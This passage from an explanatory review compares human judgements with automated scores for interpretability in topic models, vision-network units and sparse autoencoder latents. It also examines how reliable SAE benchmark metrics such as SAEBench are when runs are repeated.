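Part of the disagreement arose because participants didn't know some of the words. They said they knew most of the words in LDA's and ETM's topics over 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic began "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev", which are abbreviations from company earnings reports. Its NPMI was 0.56, but people gave it an average rating of 1.6 out of 3. A financial journalist would probably have recognised it at once. An LDA topic that began "city, mayor, state" had an NPMI of only 0.09, but every participant found the intruder. When Hoyle and colleagues left out answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores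 rose substantially, but NPMI still overstated the differences between models.

### Philosophy students and six topic models

People and automatic scores still disagree when the participants know the subject. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, trained six types of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and tested them with ten philosophy students. Five did a word-intrusion test. The other five did a new test, topic word mixing, in which they saw eight words and said whether the words came from one topic or two. The mixed sets combined very similar topics, so the test measures how distinct a model's topics are. The table ranks the models on C_v coherence and on the two human tests.

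| Model | Coherence | Word intrusion | Word mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top2Vec | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| CFMF | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| CFMF-emb | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| NMF | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| BERTopic | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| LDA | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Top2Vec had the highest coherence, but students found its intruders only 69% of the time, compared with 90% for BERTopic. Word intrusion has a Spearman correlation of −0.6 with both coherence and word mixing, the other human test, while coherence and word mixing correlate at 0.54. These correlations are only a rough guide, because there are six models, the confidence intervals are wide, and word mixing has four near ties. But Top2Vec did better than BERTopic on both coherence and word mixing, and much worse on word intrusion.

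Prouteau and colleagues also checked whether some models had easier intruders. Accuracy was slightly lower when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words, but correcting for this didn't change the order of the six models. The explanation suggested for CTM in 2009 therefore doesn't account for this reversal.

*When Lexical Change Misleads* (2026) studied topic models that follow themes over time and found that the relationship between coherence and human judgement varied with both the model and the corpus. The relationship may therefore have to be checked for each new use.

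### Which picture activates the unit

The usual human test for image networks examines one unit at a time, which is either a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel that responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image. The participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

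Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used this two-choice task to test whether larger and newer networks have units that are easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine classifiers, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The classifiers ranged from GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

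People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks weren't statistically significant. People did no better with any newer network than with GoogLeNet, and did slightly worse with the most recent designs. The networks' own accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%.

The 80% figure applies only to the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images come from the extremes of the unit's activations. When the researchers repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the reference images were synthetic ones designed to activate the unit. The units that people understood best in the easy version weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions, so the ranking of units also depends on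 the task's difficulty.

### An automatic replacement for the participants

In a follow-up, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let s(q, E⁺) be the average similarity between an image q and the strongly activating reference images, and s(q, E⁻) the same for the weakly activating ones. The difference between them is

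Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

If q⁺ is the correct choice and q⁻ the wrong one, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers set the constant α using 5% of the units from the 2023 study. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 tasks.

Across units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80. The researchers estimated that noise in the human answers capped this correlation at about 0.82. Across models, the correlation was 0.98, calculated over 14 experimental conditions because two of the nine models appear in several settings. These conditions probably include the harder versions of the task, which would spread out the scores and make a high correlation easier to reach. The 0.98 may therefore overstate how well the score separates models that people find about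 equally hard.

The better evidence comes from using the scores to predict results in advance. In each of two networks, the researchers picked 42 untested units with very high scores and 42 with very low scores, then ran the two-choice task with 236 people. Participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54), a trend the nine-model study hadn't found with natural images.

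They also followed one network through training. Its score peaked after the first pass through the data and then fell while the network became more accurate. They suspect that units detect simple things such as colours early in training and more complicated things later. A high score may therefore mean that a network's units respond to simple things, which doesn't necessarily make its decisions easier to follow.

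### Correct answers by elimination

A participant can get the two-choice task right without knowing what a unit detects. If the weakly activating images show corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, the participant can pick the other one by elimination.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry little information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32.

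In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above its own. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve. It gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained about 27 of a possible 46, a little under 60% for both. The control experiment is good evidence that raw accuracy isn't comparable between networks, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50.

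The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness, because its formula also gives credit for ruling out images that resemble the weakly activating set. Checking the score against people doing the same task can't reveal the weakness, since people use the same shortcut.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests in which participants have no second image to rule out. In one, participants click on the part of a new image where they expect a feature to appear. Their clicks are scored from 0 to 100, and chance is 50. In the other, they describe the feature in words and rate their confidence. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-B and ViT-S, were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained for general use. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

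| Model | Clicking | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models, which are about its size, on both clicking and agreement. But people were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both. Ranking the models only by how well people said they understood them would have put DINOv2 first.

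Even these human tests rely partly on automatic methods. Colin and colleagues scored the clicks against saliency heatmaps. When they used a different heatmap method, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP.

They conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance on other tasks. Their correlations between interpretability and image classification performance ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, but none was significant with only six models. The other study found a similar correlation of −0.54 across 835 models, so the two studies may not disagree.

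### Human performance as a standard

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and accept language models as judges only if the models agree closely with people. They apply this standard to an intruder test for SAE latents. Their view is reasonable because Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability in terms of what a person can understand. If nobody who needs to use a topic can tell what it is about, a high NPMI doesn't make it interpretable.

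By that argument, the standard is people's understanding, which can differ from their score on a particular test. People can pass the two-choice task by elimination or fail word intrusion on a topic that makes sense. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, only 23% of participants found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom, bath, taxes, broker, weeks", words that belong together in property listings, which the *New York Times* printed regularly. A human test is also a metric, so researchers have to check its reliability and validity.

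That check includes choosing the right participants. Hoyle and colleagues argue that the readers of topic models are people who know a subject and want to learn something from a particular collection, not generic readers. They recommend starting from what those people need. *ProxAnn* (2025) also argues for evaluating topic models by how people use them.

The intended use of a topic model can also determine which human test should count more. A historian who wants to divide an archive into separate themes needs topics that don't overlap, and so should give more weight to word mixing, where Top2Vec came first. Word intrusion, where BERTopic came first, should count more for someone who has to write a short label for every topic, because the words in each list need to be closely related.

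## Language-model features rated by people and by language models

Automated interpretability scores are used in place of human judgements, and several groups have compared the two. How well they agree depends on the score and on the task people were given.

### One latent, three scores

Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons, and researchers now apply it to SAE latents. Some show the describing model only the passages with the strongest activations, while others sample passages from several activation levels.

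*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, gives a real example. The describing model was given fifteen passages with marked words such as "round" and "circular", and wrote that the latent activates on words for round shapes. A second model then predicted which of fifteen new passages would activate the latent. One mentioned "two big round holes" and another "the eleventh round" of a racing series, so the second model had to decide whether the latent activates on the word "round" in any sense or only when it describes a shape.

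Researchers can score a latent's description in several ways. A latent might activate only on units of quantity in recipes, such as "grams" and "cups". One model might describe it as "cooking recipes" and another, more accurately, as "units of quantity in recipes".

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation. A model reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token (a word or part of a word). The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. For one short phrase, the numbers might be:

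| | Add | 200 | grams | of | flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "cooking recipes" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted from "units of quantity in recipes" | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is −0.18 for the first description and 0.92 for the second. Simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a fairly large model to give meaningful results. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues introduced scores that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers.

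In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent activates anywhere in it. "Cooking recipes" would score almost as well here as the better description, because most recipes contain quantities and most other passages aren't recipes. Jin and colleagues use a form of detection for their automated interpretability score.

In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. A judge given only the description "cooking recipes" would find a mark on "flour" as plausible as a mark on "grams", so it would be right about half the time. With the better description, it would nearly always be right. The vague description therefore passes detection but fails fuzzing. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) interpret this pattern as a sign that a description captures the general context but misses which tokens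 matter.

### Describers that contradict each other

DECODE is a tool that helps researchers find bad descriptions of latents. Kim and colleagues applied it to 16,384 latents from the language model Gemma-2-9b. Each latent had three descriptions, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each description had three scores. Kim and colleagues note that different models often write contradictory descriptions of the same latent, and that different scores can disagree about the same description.

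Nobody knows the correct descriptions, so Kim and colleagues borrow an idea from qualitative research, where agreement between people who independently code the same material makes the coding more credible. They split each description into phrases and group similar phrases. Each of the three describing models gets one point, split equally among its phrases. A phrase keeps its full value if all three models contributed to its group, half if two did, and none if only one did. The consensus score is the sum of the values the phrases keep, divided by three.

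Suppose two models describe the imagined latent as "recipes" and the third writes two phrases, "recipes" and "units of quantity". The consensus score is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.83. This is high even though "units of quantity", the phrase that identifies what the latent responds to, received no credit. Kim and colleagues recognise that the models writing the descriptions may share biases, so their tool also shows the three scores, and a person inspects the passages.

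Low consensus may also mean either that the latent responds to unrelated things or that it has a clear pattern the describing models missed, such as a shared word ending. In this study, Llama was given twenty passages sampled across activation strengths, while the other two descriptions came from a public database whose inputs were prepared differently, so some contradictions may come from the choice of passages.

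### Finding the text that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose avoid these problems by leaving out the description. Their test adapts the word intrusion test for topic models. The judge sees five short texts and has to find the intruder, which activates other latents but not the one being tested. The other four texts activate the tested latent at a similar strength. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. The test marks the activating tokens in those four texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.

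The latents came from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, and the researchers served as the human judges. In the version published in 2026, they averaged 64% over 105 latents and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the same test, and its accuracy on each latent had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with people's. A Paulo and Belrose preprint from July 2025 had reported 65% accuracy and a correlation of 0.85 on 56 latents, so the results changed little when the sample nearly doubled. Smaller models can be much worse at the test. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its correlation with people was 0.52.

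People mostly found the latents more interpretable than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose welcome this difference because it suggests that language models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. The difference also means that a model's accuracy shouldn't be used to estimate human accuracy, even if it ranks the latents well.

The human raters designed the test and know SAEs well, so they may do better than other readers would. They did only 10 to 20 trials on most latents. With ten trials and a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the order of two similar latents is largely due to chance. In a smaller comparison of 40 latents, with three to five trials each, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's.

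Paulo and Belrose also compared human accuracy on the intruder test with other automatic scores:

| Automatic score | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Example embedding, fine-tuned | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder test, language model as judge | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Example embedding, without fine-tuning | 0.42 |

The example embedding score measures whether texts that activate a latent are more similar to each other than to texts that don't. It uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so it needs neither a description of the latent nor a large language model. In the preprint, the score used an off-the-shelf model and had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings. For the published version, Paulo and Belrose switched to a different model and fine-tuned it on latents from another network. They still conclude that the score correlates less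 with human ratings than a language-model judge does, but their table doesn't support this, because the top three correlations are too close to separate with about a hundred latents.

Detection is clearly lower, which matters because researchers often use it to compare SAEs. It was also the outlier when a language model did the intruder test on latents from Gemma 2 9B, with a correlation of 0.67 with that test, compared with 0.83 for fuzzing.

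This could be partly due to the tests' format. Fuzzing and the intruder test both mark activating tokens, but detection can't mark them without giving away the answer. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the off-the-shelf embedding model did badly partly because it couldn't interpret the marks. If so, fuzzing may agree with people partly because it gives the judge the same clues people had. The people in this study didn't do the detection task, so detection's low correlation could come from the change of task, the change of judge, or both.

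The result also depends on which activations researchers choose. Accuracy was up to 20 points higher on a latent's strongest activations than on its weakest. In another version of the test, all five texts activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. When that text was a weak activation and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time, so strong and weak activations of the same latent often look different. A description based only on the strongest activations may therefore not fit the weaker ones.

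### Other studies with human raters

Two studies from 2024 had people rate features. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested an SAE design that separates deciding whether a latent is active from estimating how strongly. At many of the places tested in the models, it needed half as many active latents as the standard design for comparable reconstruction. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters didn't know which design each latent came from, and they answered yes (2), maybe (1) or no (0) to whether it was interpretable.

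The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.060. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the gated latents were at least comparable to the standard ones. So a clear advantage in reconstruction came with at most a small advantage in interpretability. Each latent had only one rater, so the study can't show how much raters would disagree about the same latent.

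In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the interpretability of neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M. The crowdworkers rated SAE features significantly more interpretable than neurons, and features from the paper's circuits more interpretable than randomly chosen features. Neurons and SAE features are very different units, so comparing them is easier than comparing two SAE designs.

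More recent studies have mostly used people to check a language-model judge. Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators at a university, all with high-school-level English. For each of 30 latents, the annotators read the activating passages, wrote their own description and predicted which of fifteen new passages would activate the latent. On average, 97.3% of each annotator's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. But the correlation between the human and model scores for each latent averaged only 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86.

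### How 97% agreement can hide a different order

The two figures differ because the first counts single predictions and the second compares latents. Suppose GPT-5-mini gets all fifteen predictions right for latent A and fourteen right for latent B, while a person gets fourteen right for A and all fifteen right for B. They agree on 28 of 30 predictions, or 93%, but their scores rank the two latents in opposite orders.

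When most scores are close to perfect, one or two predictions can decide the order of the latents. Each annotator differed from GPT-5-mini on 10 to 15 of the 450 predictions, which is enough to reverse several pairs of latents. The two measures of agreement also rank the annotators differently. The first annotator matched the model most often (97.8%) but had a correlation of 0.74, while the third matched it slightly less often (97.6%) and had a correlation of 0.86.

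The differences between SAE designs can be just as small. GPT-5-mini gave the three best designs average scores of 0.924, 0.921 and 0.920. A 2.7% disagreement with people could change that order if it affected one design more than another, although random disagreements would tend to cancel out over many latents. The human check covered only 30 latents from two of the five designs, so it can't show whether the order would change. Jin and colleagues also rescored all five designs with GPT-5 and got the same order, which suggests that the choice between these two OpenAI models matters little, but not that people would agree with them. The gaps between the top three scores are also smaller than the variation between repeated training runs.

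Matching totals are even weaker evidence of agreement. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o sorted 100 features into low-level, high-level and undiscernible. The percentages in each category were nearly identical. But if both had called half the features low-level and half high-level, they could have disagreed about every feature and still produced identical percentages. Most of their interpretability ratings differed by less than two points on a five-point scale, which is a loose margin because the average scores of the best designs in the study were less than one point apart.

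In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. They judged whether an explanation plausibly connected what activates a feature with what the feature makes the model more likely to write. A rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as a pass. The pass decisions of the automatic judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched one researcher's for 95.0% of features and the other's for 92.5%. The Spearman rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.78.

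Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two researchers agreed on 92.5% of pass decisions, with a κ of 0.826, which implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Their agreement is strong even after correcting for chance, but the sample has only 40 features. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol as a second judge on a larger set, it agreed with DeepSeek on only 80.4% of pass decisions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65. Close agreement between one model and two people doesn't mean another model would give the same ranking.

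### What a correct answer shows about understanding

People and models could agree perfectly even if the answers didn't require understanding. In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose called a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning and therefore tell activating texts from others. The published version requires only that a person can tell the texts apart. The intruder test measures interpretability in this second sense almost by definition, but passing it doesn't show that a person understands the latent.

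A judge could sometimes pick the intruder because its marked words look random, without working out what the other four texts have in common. For the recipe latent, those four would have marks on words like "grams" and "cups", while the intruder might have them on "the" and "because". An automatic judge could use the same shortcut, just as it could use elimination in the two-choice image task. Marking the tokens in the intruder that activate some other latent would make this shortcut harder to use.

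Tests based on a few passages can also miss exceptions. In feature absorption, a latent that seems to respond to every word starting with S doesn't respond to "short" because a more specific latent responds instead. "Words starting with S" would then be a misleading description, but fifteen test passages might never include the exception. Jin and colleagues found that two SAE designs, Batch TopK and Matryoshka, had the same average automated interpretability score over five training runs, 0.931, but absorption rates of 19% and 4%, respectively.

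All the scores in this section except Liu and colleagues' concern what activates a latent, which may differ from how the latent affects the model's output. Liu and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. They found that activation and effect differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both. That figure is rough, because a language model classified the features and the two researchers agreed on only 70% of such labels in their sample. Still, someone could answer every detection question about a latent correctly without knowing its effect on the output.

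A more demanding test is to run the language model with latents' real activations replaced by ones predicted from their descriptions. If the descriptions capture what matters, the model should keep working well. Paulo and Belrose had earlier tried this, and the results were mostly negative.

People's judgements did better in an experiment by Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They then inspected the 67 SAE features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

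Marks and colleagues couldn't do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. The experiment used one task and a very small model, but it tested whether people understood the features well enough to predict the effect of removing them. It didn't use automated scores, so we can't tell from it whether detection or fuzzing would have identified the features that people could judge correctly.

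## Sparse autoencoder benchmarks that change their verdict when repeated

When two metrics rank two SAEs in opposite orders, the disagreement may only reflect noise in the metrics, and repeating the measurements helps to check this. If one metric's ranking reverses when only the random sample changes, noise may be enough to explain why it disagrees with the other metric.

Two studies from 2026 repeated sparse autoencoder (SAE) evaluations, one for the scores of single latents and the other for benchmark results on whole SAEs. Their results seem to conflict, because automated interpretability scores look almost worthless in one study and fairly steady in the other.

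### Scoring the same latents again

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, aimed to score about 250 latents in each experiment, from SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection and fuzzing, plus a score called purity, which is high if the passages that activate a latent most strongly are the ones that fit its description. They then changed one arbitrary choice at a time:

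- The corpus was the Pile (the SAEs' training data), C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- The sample was one of five random draws, each with 10 of a latent's 100 most strongly activating passages.
- The describing model was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording was the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. To measure reliability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

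ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance due to stable differences between latents, and σ²_within is the variance in a single latent's score when the arbitrary choice changes. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. If the standard deviation within latents rises to 0.3, the ICC drops to 0.1, and most of the difference between two latents' scores is noise. By convention, ICC values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or higher are good. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

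| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Sample of passages | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Describing model | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |

An estimate of a ratio of variances can be negative, even though the true ratio can't, if a latent's own scores differ from each other slightly more than expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of −0.021 runs from −0.073 to 0.036, so the true value is probably about zero. A latent's simulation score on one sample therefore gave almost no information about its score on the next.

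One latent on Pythia-160M shows how this happens. All five samples produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The latent's detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Because the description hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the swings to the passages used for testing. They also warn that researchers can't check whether scores are reliable by comparing descriptions.

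The choice of sample also affects which latents look best. For detection on Pythia-160M, the reported overlaps imply that two paraphrases shared about nine of their ten highest-scoring latents, but two samples of passages shared only about one. Anyone who picks the "most interpretable" latents for closer study would get a different list after drawing new passages.

The low ICC values have different causes for different scores. Part of the simulation score's instability seems to come from how the experiment was run. Its average over all the Pythia-160M latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five samples, although random differences should mostly average out over more than 200 latents. The five samples also ranked in the same order by average score on Apertus-8B. Something probably affected every latent in a sample at once, such as a random seed that picked passages from the same positions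 in each latent's list. A shared shift lowers this kind of ICC without changing the order of the latents. But the published averages and standard deviations imply that the ICC would still be only about 0.12 without the shift, so the order of the latents also changed between samples.

Detection's average, by contrast, stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the latents' scores were also close together, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. With twenty test passages per latent, one different answer can move a score by 0.05. Detection's ICC is low partly because the latents differed so little.

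Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition, even rewording. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's finding that fuzzing agreed with people much better than detection did. In the newer study, the average fuzzing score on Pythia-160M was between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so this version of the test may have barely worked. The result is a good reason to check a fuzzing pipeline before using it, but it is weak evidence against fuzzing in general.

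### When a change of corpus is informative

A low ICC across corpora may reflect specialised latents rather than noise, in which case a latent's high score on one kind of text and low score on another could both be right. For example, one latent had a simulation score of 0.81 on the Pile, where its description was about products, services and technical processes, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, where its description was about disclosures and directives. The latent may respond to something that is easier to describe in the Pile than in Wikipedia.

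Van der Ben and colleagues raise this point themselves and give two reasons to think that noise is also involved. The Pile and C4 both contain general web text, so specialisation shouldn't matter much between them, but the scores were still inconsistent. The researchers had also expected average scores to differ more between less similar corpora, and mostly they didn't. Both reasons are fair, but neither shows how much of the inconsistency comes from noise and how much from specialisation. The results for samples don't have this ambiguity, because every passage came from the same corpus and a score shouldn't depend on which ten were picked.

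### Differences between SAE designs

Developers often use these scores to compare SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the standard design, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest activations across a batch of text. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attribute 50% of the variance to the sample, 38% to the corpus and 2% to the design. The design's largest share for any score was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 46%. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, since it adds up four sources of variation, including a switch from web text to computer code, and sets them against differences among only three SAEs per model. But the average scores also show that the direction of the differences depends on the score:

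| SAE design | Simulation, Pythia | Detection, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.637 | 0.618 |
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.508 | 0.700 |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.619 |

On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAE came last on simulation and first on detection. On Apertus-8B, BatchTopK did the same.

The reversal on Apertus-8B may have little to do with the SAE designs. In the paper's experiment on describing models, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.672 on simulation and 0.617 on detection, almost exactly the Matryoshka SAE's scores. That experiment apparently used the same corpus, describing model and judge as the comparison of designs. Since the difference between the two SAEs nearly disappeared, it is not good evidence about which design is better.

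Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several samples before comparing designs, and reporting the ICC or the overlap between the top latents. They consider automated scores the most scalable way to interpret latents and don't conclude that researchers should give them up.

### The eight metrics in SAEBench

SAEBench scores whole SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 of them, of seven designs.

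| Group | Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well descriptions predict which passages activate a latent |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well a classifier that sees only a few latents can recognise a labelled concept |
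| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How often the latents for a word's first letter miss words they should respond to |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier |
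| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about something and leave its other facts alone |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge but keeps other knowledge |

Loss recovered is (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀), where H is the language model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If H is 2.5, H* is 2.65 and H₀ is 10, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

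SCR automates the experiment by Marks and colleagues in which a classifier confused profession with gender. Its score is the fraction of the possible gain in accuracy that is achieved by removing latents. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, an unbiased one is 90% accurate, and removing the gender latents raises the biased one to 75%, the score is 0.5. For RAVEL, a good SAE might let researchers make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

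Among SAEs with 65,000 latents, of which 40 to 200 were typically active at once, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They did slightly worse than other designs on the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, the reconstruction measure that developers had mostly reported, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have rejected them.

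Karvonen and colleagues had already seen one of their own results reverse. In the first version of the benchmark, from December 2024, standard SAEs had less feature absorption than newer designs. After the researchers improved their training method, standard SAEs had the most. The researchers think the earlier SAEs did well because many of their latents never activated. If so, the low absorption scores were repeatable but resulted from poor training, and it was a mistake to attribute them to the design.

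### Repeating the benchmark on one SAE

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, later audited five of its metrics and a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. The audit left out absorption and unlearning. Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same SAE from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, changing only the random seed.

From the spread of the five scores, one can work out how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each is informative. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s estimated from only five runs, the usual 95% test requires a difference of 2.78 of those standard deviations:

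minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
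| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The automated interpretability score is steadier, but one run still can't separate the closest SAE designs. Jin and colleagues' three best designs were within 0.004 of each other, a quarter of the minimum reliable difference here, although their pipeline differed and may have had different noise.

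RAVEL's disentanglement score is the average of a cause score, for changing the intended fact, and an isolation score, for leaving other facts alone. The average varied little between runs, but each part had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, so the two parts must have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. A researcher who cares about only one part needs a gap of about 0.07 to tell two autoencoders apart.

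Averaging several runs lowers the minimum. By Chanin's formula, three runs per SAE bring it down to about 2.3s and five to about 1.5s. (The paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.)

The steadiness of automated interpretability scores here is consistent with the findings of van der Ben and colleagues, who studied the scores of single latents. SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents, and independent errors shrink in an average. If each latent's score has a random error of 0.1, the average has an error of only about 0.1/√1000, or 0.003, close to the 0.004 that Chanin measured. Averaging doesn't remove errors that affect all the latents at once, such as the shift in simulation scores between samples. It also doesn't help someone who wants to know whether one particular latent is interpretable.

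### Training the SAEs again

Repeating the evaluation doesn't capture the noise from training, because training the same design twice produces two different SAEs. To measure this noise, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, from one to four.

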